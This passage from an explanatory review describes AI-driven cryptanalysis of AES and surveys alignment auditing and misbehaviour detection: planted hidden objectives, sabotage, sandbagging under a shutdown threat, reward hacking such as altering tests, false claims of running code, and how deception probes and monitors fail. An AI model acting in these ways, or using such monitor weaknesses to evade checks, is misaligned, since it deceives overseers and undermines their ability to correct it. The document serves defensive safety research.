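Mythos Preview avoided guessing a second byte, which changes the values in the list. That byte acts through the S-box, an AES lookup table that follows an algebraic formula. The model used the formula to rewrite the list so that the remaining unknown only multiplies every value by one number and adds another. Neither operation changes the ratios of differences between values. With ordinary numbers, the gaps in the list 2, 5, 11 are 3 and 6, so the second is twice the first. Multiplying each number by 4 and adding 7 gives 15, 27, 51. The gaps become 12 and 24, and the second is still twice the first. The model's fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, applies the same idea to byte arithmetic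 and also ignores the order of the list.

This reduced the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The first version of the fingerprint took so long to compute that it cancelled the gain, but the model found shortcuts. The running time fell from 2⁹⁹ encryptions to between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts the work. The attack is still impractical because it needs the 2¹⁰⁵ messages, and Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that collecting them is now the bottleneck. In a variant that balances messages, time and memory, the improvement is only about sixfold.

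They describe the bridge as the 2010 trick's counterpart at the other end of the cipher. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity.

Claude was reluctant to try attacking AES. It first reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". Cryptographers have good reason to think AES is strong, and Claude had presumably learned this from them. A researcher replied that models need a lot of prompting because they assume such problems are impossible. Claude then rewrote its own set-up to demand new ideas. Once the target was seven rounds, the researcher sent only three more substantive prompts in three days, telling Claude not to settle for easy attacks or switch to another cipher.

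Unlike the models that searched for software bugs, this one had instructions to find something new in kind. According to Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), an account that the model edited for clarity, its instructions were to find a new family of attacks, as original as differential cryptanalysis was in 1990. They ruled out five known families as the main approach, including meet-in-the-middle. The run produced the bridge, but the final attack was still a meet-in-the-middle attack. This is good evidence that the model tends to return to known methods. However, the standard was very high, since the instructions named only five breakthroughs of that rank between 1990 and 2015.

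### Checking what the model found

The HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the key it recovers can sign a message. Nobody can check the AES attack this way, because it would take 2⁸⁹ steps, too many to run. The model had the idea for the AES attack within about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

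Nasr and Carlini proved that the fingerprint has the properties the attack needs, and a computer checked part of the proof. They also ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. At that size the attack is slower than trying every key, so the test confirmed only that the parts work together. To check the claimed speed, they timed the two basic operations that the full attack would repeat.

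Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck as models produce more research. It is more confident in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because that attack recovers a randomly chosen key within a few hours.

Models can help with checking too. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) proposed an attack that would have been far faster than Mythos Preview's if several unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI help. When he doubled the size of the problem, a quantity that helps determine the running time rose from about 242 to 87,330, far too large an increase for the attack to work as proposed. He traced the failure to one assumption. Cong Ling, one of the paper's four authors, later wrote to other researchers that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

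Ease of checking also matters in pure mathematics. Anthropic announced in July that another of its models, Claude Fable 5, had resolved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. The model's counterexample passes the test but cannot be undone. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can check it extremely quickly but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample consists entirely of ordinary polynomials, so in one sense it is a recombination, yet it settled a famous problem. But mathematicians had stated in advance exactly what a counterexample would have to do, so the result shows that a model can search well for a specified target, not that it can recognise a failure nobody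 has defined.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The July attacks did not affect any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

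Widely used cryptography has usually faced much longer scrutiny than HAWK did, so these discoveries may be more impressive than the July attacks. But the companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models again combined published tools or found new mathematics.

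## Alignment audits of models with planted behaviours

Learned auditors also do *alignment auditing*, which means examining a trained model for unwanted goals or habits, such as flattering users, faking results or sabotaging its developer's work. AI companies audit their most capable models before releasing them, and other models now do much of this auditing.

It is hard to tell how much an audit has missed, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then check whether the auditor finds it without being told what it is.

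### The first auditing game

Companies usually train a chatbot with the help of a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to score answers roughly as people would. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model has a bias, the chatbot may learn to exploit it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game, published in March, in which researchers planted this kind of fault:

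1. They made up 52 biases. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette.
2. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described the biases as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.
4. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model exploited the remaining biases without being trained to. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

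Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three could also study a sample of its training data. After some open exploration, Anthropic showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with access to the data succeeded.

The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into concepts a person can interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which concepts became active, and found one that led to the documents about biases. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well.

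Once a team had those documents, it could copy the list of biases or ask the model for it. An auditor normally has to work out what a set of odd behaviours has in common to recognise a new kind of failure. The people who planted this goal had already written that down, and Anthropic warns that real training data may contain no such explanation. The fourth team was more like an auditor facing an unknown failure, but one team's result is weak evidence.

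The game also produced two techniques that later auditors reused. In the first, auditors began the model's answer with a sentence about what it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. In the second, researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation. It revealed more in that role because it had learned to withhold the information only as the assistant.

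### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced language-model agents that researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like.

The *investigator agent* could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal concepts. It won the March game in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea, as the models in Kettle's rediscovery test did with timing attacks. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high, because Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game.

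The investigations could be long. In one run that Anthropic published, the agent spent its first 100 turns chatting with the model and cataloguing its behaviour, then began searching the training data at turn 126. It was still testing alternative explanations after turn 440.

An *evaluation agent* wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it.

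The *red-teaming agent* had less information to work with. It held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read. One commenter on the post pointed out that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, doing deliberately poor research and writing programs only to pass their tests.

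Anthropic also used the red-teaming agent on its Claude 4 models, where it found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift into blissful, mystical talk. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so although it is only one case, it is better evidence than the score of 7 out of 10 that an agent can find something unforeseen.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more varied test with 14 behaviours, some familiar and some odd. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gets increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

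The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other used 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then submitted ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

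| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made conversations from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

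The three best tools were *black-box*, which means they used only the model's inputs and outputs. They were also *scaffolded*: a helper model wrote many different inputs, ran them all and gave the results to the investigator agent. Without a helper, the same techniques made almost no difference, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it.

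The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger protection. When the agent could continue raw text with a helper, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. As in the first game, auditors did best when the model had been trained on a written description of its fault.

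The agent also failed in cases where it had good evidence. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues remark that coming up with the right hypothesis from so many possibilities is harder than checking it, which is easy. The vulnerability classifiers made a similar mistake when they detected a flaw but labelled it as a more common one.

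Suggestions from another tool could also narrow the agent's search. When it had summaries from Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, an idea the agent almost never raised on its own.

Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. Someone who had never spoken to the model could list ten common complaints about chatbots and would probably include flattery. A useful baseline would be the score of an agent that guesses without access to the model. Such an agent would be unlikely to guess another of the 14 behaviours, in which the model hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is producing training data.

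### Petri and Bloom

Petri is a free tool for testing many scenarios quickly. People first write *seed instructions*, which describe a situation to set up or a behaviour to probe. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software the target model tries to use, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement, *Petri*, reports tests of 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The tests produced behaviours including deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse.

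The second version of Petri had 181 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises people writing new ones to brainstorm widely, read safety research, study real incidents and talk to colleagues. It also asks outsiders to contribute, because a more varied collection is more likely to uncover failures nobody has seen. So Petri can find something its users did not expect, but mostly in situations somebody thought to try.

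AuditBench gives some idea of how much the seed instructions matter. The default instructions concentrate on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. When the investigator could read Petri's conversations, it identified models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

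In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's internal version of Petri, which had about 700 seed instructions. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it from auditors, and added two harmless models. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then read some of the highest-scoring conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

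The judge had correctly flagged most of the individual acts of sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of conversations. The audited models all misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the averages less useful. Bowman found many of the incriminating conversations by looking at those that scored high for bizarre behaviour. That score is a fairly general oracle, because a judge can score behaviour as bizarre without identifying the kind of failure.

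Bloom depends more directly on a person's hypothesis. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain the four stages that follow:

1. One agent studies the description and works out what to measure.
2. Another invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. Another plays through the scenarios with the target model.
4. A judge scores each conversation, and a further judge writes a report on the whole set.

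Bloom distinguished models with a planted behaviour from ordinary ones for nine out of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for exploring what a model might do and Bloom for measuring how often it shows a particular behaviour.

Even a short description can change what an audit finds. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for *reward hacking*, here meaning unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a summary of a published benchmark on reward hacking and examples of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. The summary alone produced most of this effect. But when they used another team's description and scenarios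 for the same behaviour, the summary and examples no longer made a clear difference.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a non-profit had taken over Petri, which was then in its third version. According to Anthropic, this version incorporates Bloom and makes tests more realistic and easier to adapt. None of these changes gives the auditor a way to generate its own hypotheses.

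### Searching with less guidance

Other recent tools also automate much of the search, but a person still chooses what to look for. SURF, introduced in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), finds varied examples of a failure only after someone has described that failure in words. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor take over an existing conversation and watch without pushing the model to misbehave, but the auditor still follows seed instructions.

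Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, removed the need to know what triggers a behaviour, though the auditor must still supply examples of it. They briefly train a model on blatant examples while letting only a small part of the model change. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the adjustable parameters allowed to change, it reached 64% of the level of this behaviour that full training produced. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which it had been seen to do before.

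A search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found the false claims about running code. Kane and colleagues describe it as a large evolutionary search for ways to make models behave unexpectedly. Such a search repeatedly varies the most successful prompts. It found no prompts that led to angry outbursts or drug recommendations, which suggests that it also targeted particular behaviours. False claims about running code were not new either, since the research lab Transluce had reported them in OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025.

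A method in *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to working without a hypothesis. The researchers gave one model a hidden preference for owls and another a hidden preference for Fanta. Both models seemed normal on unrelated subjects. When instructed to look for hidden preferences without being told the subject, Petri found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The AuditBench investigator found them in 13% and 17%, respectively.

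For each altered model, they then attached a small add-on to the original model and trained it to copy the altered model's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it learned mainly the strongest and most consistent one. With the add-on, the original model expressed the preference much more openly, and Petri now found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them.

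Comparing the retrained model with the original requires no assumptions about owls or drinks, just as the fuzzer that found Zenbleed required none about registers. In principle, the comparison could reveal a habit nobody had imagined. But companies retrain models to change them, so a difference isn't necessarily a failure. Something still has to judge whether the difference matters, and in these tests people had told the auditor to look for preferences.

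Anthropic has also worked on less targeted searches. According to its summaries, *abstractive red-teaming* looks for categories of user questions that make a model act out of character, and *introspection adapters* train a model to report habits it picked up in later training. Abstractive red-teaming still requires an idea of what counts as out of character. Introspection adapters might reveal a habit that no auditor would think to ask about, if the model can describe it.

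### Is a planted behaviour new to the auditor?

Someone had to think of a behaviour in order to plant it. Researchers had also discussed many of these kinds of behaviour for years, so the auditing models had probably trained on descriptions of them. Researchers were writing about sycophancy in chatbots by 2023, and several of AuditBench's behaviours, including self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, had appeared in Anthropic's experiments in 2025. An auditor that finds a flattering model may therefore only be checking for a fault described in its training data.

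The investigator in AuditBench still had to find the behaviour without being told what to look for. Knowing that chatbots can have political biases doesn't reveal that a particular model opposes AI regulation when users ask about specific laws. Some of the behaviours are so odd that published research is unlikely to suggest them. If a model keeps defending the dignity of household objects, an auditor could notice simply because assistants don't normally do that.

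This reply is right about the search. The tests show that an auditor can find an instance nobody has pointed out to it, sometimes with only a general sense of what is normal. They provide much less evidence about recognition, because someone had already defined each behaviour and the judge only had to match a guess to that definition. If an auditor had described a real failure that nobody had planted, the judge would have marked it wrong. This could well happen, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults Llama already had.

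Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out. But they trained their models to resist revealing their faults, and a naturally faulty model might reveal its fault when asked.

A fairer test would use failures that people discovered after the auditor's training data ends. It could work like this:

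1. Choose an auditor whose training data ends on a known date.
2. Train some models to have failures that people first described after that date, and others to have failures that were already well known.
3. Match the two groups so that the failures appear equally often in ordinary conversation, and add some models with no planted failure.
4. Tell the auditor only that something may be wrong, without seed instructions or a list of bad behaviours.
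5. Ask it to describe the general pattern and predict what the model will do in situations it hasn't tried.

The predictions would test recognition, much as the untrained biases in the first game tested whether the model had learned a general goal. If the auditor found 60% of the familiar failures and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, its training would not seem to limit it much. If it found only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, much of its earlier success would be due to familiarity. Without the matched group, a low score might only mean that the new failures were harder to trigger.

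Researchers would struggle to find enough suitable failures. People have speculated for decades about how AI systems might go wrong, so a failure first observed in 2026 may resemble a thought experiment from 2010. The researchers would have to search the auditor's training data for such descriptions, as with the held-out class tests in security. They could use an older auditor to get more failures to choose from, but it would also be less capable. If it missed one, they could not tell whether it lacked knowledge of the failure or was a weaker investigator.

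## Misbehaviour detectors tested on kinds they were not built for

An auditing tool like Petri has to provoke bad behaviour before it can report any. A monitor watches a model in ordinary use, where users supply the inputs, so its success depends almost entirely on how well its oracle recognises bad behaviour. Researchers can also test small monitors on classes held out of training, as in the test on network attacks.

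### Three designs

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A *transcript reader* is a language model that reads a conversation and judges it against written instructions. An *anomaly detector* learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs.

One of the simplest probes that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests uses the difference between a model's average activations when it is deceptive and when it is honest. Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (1, 2) when it was honest and (3, 2) when it was deceptive. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 0, then adds the results. An average honest answer scores 2 and an average deceptive one scores 6, so a sensible threshold is 4, halfway between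 them.

Suppose a coding assistant misbehaves in a way nobody has seen before, by hiding notes in the files it edits for later copies of itself to read. If its activations are (1, 9), the probe gives a score of 2, the same as for an average honest answer. An anomaly detector would flag the 9 if the second activation had always stayed close to 2. But it would be just as likely to flag (1, 9) if the cause were new but harmless, such as the first user to write in Welsh.

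A transcript reader can read the notes themselves. Whether it reports them depends on its instructions, which must either cover hidden notes or be general enough for it to infer that an assistant shouldn't leave them.

### Deception probes

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes to detect deception from a model's activations. Its researchers placed factual statements after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and trained the probes to distinguish the two cases. They then tested the probes on a different kind of deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts that the test scenarios included insider trading, where the model deceived people without being told to.

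The probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found a mistake in the released code, which had set the threshold from individual pieces of text instead of whole responses. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The corrected result is still good evidence that a probe can carry over from one kind of deception to another.

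Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, tested detectors on a wider range of lies. It defines a lie relative to what the model believes. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a contest that adopted this definition, researchers first ask the model about a subject several times without pressure to lie. If the answers are consistent and the model later contradicts them, the researchers count the later answer as a lie.

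Some of the lies in Liars' Bench come from models instructed to lie, and others from models trained to lie. One trained model assumes the user is a man but denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo's type of probe did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings, as did a detector that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in its answers.

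A probe's failure to flag a false statement is hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false isn't necessarily lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may just produce the words automatically. In either case, there might be no internal sign of lying for the probe to find.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

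The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

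The drop has more than one cause. The first two detectors were still close to chance when the researchers merely instructed ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret, so they were bad at detecting this style of lie even in models without special training. The third scored 0.85 on the same instructed lies, so its later drop probably came from the training.

The threshold was also part of the problem. Given a random lie and a random honest answer, Apollo's type of probe scored the lie higher about 75% of the time. Its scores therefore contained some information about the lies, but the threshold that suited ordinary conversations was wrong for these answers.

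A language model that read the transcripts scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But it could read the reasoning, and the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

### Leaving out kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran a held-out class test in August. They collected lies in 12 settings. In one, they told a model it would be shut down if its chess rating went above 1,200, and it chose a worse move than it could find without the threat. This deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. Other models changed a correct answer to agree with the user, or gave a false explanation of how they reached an answer.

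The researchers then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" after each transcript, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not help.

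Detectors transferred best between similar kinds of lies. One trained to spot false denials of a skill involving ASCII text also did well on the chess cases, in which the model pretended to be worse than it was (sandbagging). Most detectors trained on other types missed sandbagging almost completely, and training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role.

Hopkins and colleagues give three possible reasons. First, a model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, they used examples to teach models that a star marks the right choice, then put the star next to a wrong one. A model picked the starred answer and justified it with a plausible argument about charts and graphs. If the part of the model that wrote the argument had no access to the star's influence, it could not have reported it. Second, some of the other lies may have been reflexes.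 Third, a model playing a company spokesman may temporarily believe what the spokesman says.

In all three cases, some of the training examples would not be lies in the intended sense, so the detector could score well on them only by learning what each setting looks like. The labels were uncertain, since about a quarter changed when the researchers had GPT-5 check them.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from one model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, much as the vulnerability classifiers had apparently learned the coding habits of particular projects.

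*Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separated lies from honest answers perfectly on subjects it had not trained on. For example, after training on geography, it also worked on science and history. But every lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may only have learned to recognise the game. Someone who tested it only on new subjects would have concluded that it could detect lies in general.

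A company could instead use a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and reports that choosing the best single probe for all types raised the score by 0.032, while matching probes to types could raise it by up to 0.108. Matching is useful for known types, but nobody can match a probe to a type they haven't thought of.

A large general-purpose model may need no such training. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Those scores may be high partly because GPT-5 supplied the final labels, and two large models may judge alike. Still, the result suggests that a model's general knowledge can be more useful for detecting unfamiliar lies than training on examples of familiar ones.

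### Transcript readers and reward hacking

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a benchmark that divides reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, into 54 categories. In one example, a user wants slow code to run within a time limit, and the assistant changes the limit instead of speeding up the code. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and software engineers checked them. The final set has 517 transcripts, of which 249 are harmless.

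The models that judged the transcripts did not see the list of categories. They had to decide whether the assistant had cheated and describe how, which makes the test closer to a search for unfamiliar cheating than it would be if they had chosen from the list.

The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Each figure is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising cheating and one for recognising harmless work, rather than the share of cheating the judge caught. The 45% is a weak result, because a judge that called all 517 transcripts harmless would average about 33%, scoring 0 for cheating and about 65% for harmless work.

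Comparing transcripts probably helps because the judge can see what ordinary attempts look like. Judges were better at identifying the type of cheating when 90% of the transcripts in a group were harmless than when 25% were. If a model has learned a new way of cheating and uses it in most of its attempts, the honest attempts will look like the exceptions. Engler and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because they inferred a program's unwritten rules from what most of its code did.

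The judges were good at catching mechanical cheating, such as altering a test, but poor at catching cases that depended on the purpose of the task, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the misses and found that judges often let cheating pass because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the assistant had admitted what it was doing. Judges also dismissed deliberately poor solutions as ordinary engineering flaws, even when a revised prompt gave them more guidance. A new kind of misbehaviour could go unreported in the same way.

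When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts one at a time, it never flagged a harmless one, but it missed most of the cheating, even though it had written the examples itself. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it could compare ten transcripts at once. Comparison apparently made the model more willing or more able to use knowledge it already had.

Later results look much better overall. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples of reward hacking from eleven datasets and tested six fairly cheap models as judges on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.96, and the two strongest that completed the test wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of harmless transcripts. But on TRACE and one other dataset, in which the assistants used tools over many turns, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate and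 caught about 25 to 28 points less of the cheating. Those transcripts differ from the rest in length, subject and type of cheating, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

Training a judge on examples of misbehaviour doesn't reliably help it detect unfamiliar kinds. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a small language model on 153,581 examples, mostly of misbehaviour that was easy to produce. The model got better at spotting similar misbehaviour, but not reliably at spotting strategies it had not trained on. By contrast, Quan and colleagues held out six whole datasets and found that training improved results on five of them. The two findings are compatible, because a held-out dataset can still contain familiar kinds of cheating. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that unseen attacks on AI safeguards mostly recombine parts of earlier ones. If so, a detector that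 could recognise those parts might need to generalise less.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning a model needs to get a passing answer, on the assumption that a model using a loophole needs less, so the detector does not have to recognise the cheating itself. (This method is also called TRACE, but is unrelated to the benchmark.) Grouping answers by this measure let its developers find previously unknown loopholes in a dataset. Someone else has to explain the loopholes, and the method would miss cheating that takes as much reasoning as honest work.

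### Flagging an output that has an unusual cause

Anomaly detectors have the best chance, in principle, of catching something nobody has described. Paul Christiano set out an ambitious version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). His detector checks whether the model produced a normal-looking output for the usual reason, rather than looking for unusual inputs or outputs.

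In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to replace the diamond with a good fake between two frames, the system will predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector that compared only pictures would miss the swap. A *mechanistic anomaly detector* would examine the computation inside the system and flag the prediction because the usual explanation no longer applies.

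Let f(x) be some feature of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over a trusted set of examples. On a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that normally make f vary. If a large part of it has some other cause, the detector flags x*, so nobody has to list the ways to steal a diamond.

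The same idea might catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to gain by it, and behaves badly once it sees an opportunity. Its honest and dishonest answers might come from the same parts of the model, but for different reasons. Christiano wrote that the field did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and that there was a good chance finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

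Researchers have so far tested much simpler methods. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-type names, then had to flag the Bob-type cases among harder questions with names they had not seen.

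One method measures how far a new set of activations lies from the trusted average, in units of how much each activation normally varies. In the earlier example, suppose the two activations average (1, 2) and normally vary by about 0.5 and 1, independently of each other. The distance of (1, 9) is then

√(((1 − 1)/0.5)² + ((9 − 2)/1)²) = 7

standard deviations, which is a clear anomaly.

The table shows AUROC scores for four of the tasks, averaged over the detectors. Again, 0.5 is chance.

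| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic, but on other tasks it varied widely between models and was often close to chance. No detector was effective in every case. Testing only on arithmetic would have greatly overstated how well these detectors work on the other tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same project, found that methods based on the workings of the model did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations.

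### When harmless novelty looks anomalous

Harmless novelty also looks anomalous, as network defenders had already found. Christiano's proposal partly answers this objection, because a model can still answer an unusual question in the usual way. For example, a model that has learned to add should add two unfamiliar numbers by the same method as before. But Christiano also conceded that a model might behave anomalously on a harmless input. One of the core problems discussed in Filan (2023), an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, is how to relate such anomalies to bad behaviour.

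In an earlier version of the quirky models test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got worse on most tasks. Some of the earlier success probably came from flagging new names, which are harmless in themselves.

A set of science questions had another harmless change: over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones. Almost every test question therefore differed from the trusted ones, whether or not the model was using the faulty rule, and the detectors averaged 0.52 on Mistral. But they averaged 0.91 on the same model for the population questions, where the change was equally extreme, so a harmless change doesn't always prevent detectors from finding the harmful one.

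Narrowing the definition of normal makes more harmless cases look abnormal, while widening it risks counting misbehaviour as normal. The impossibility theorems for unfamiliar cases imply that no definition is right for every possible failure.

### Ten cases in a million

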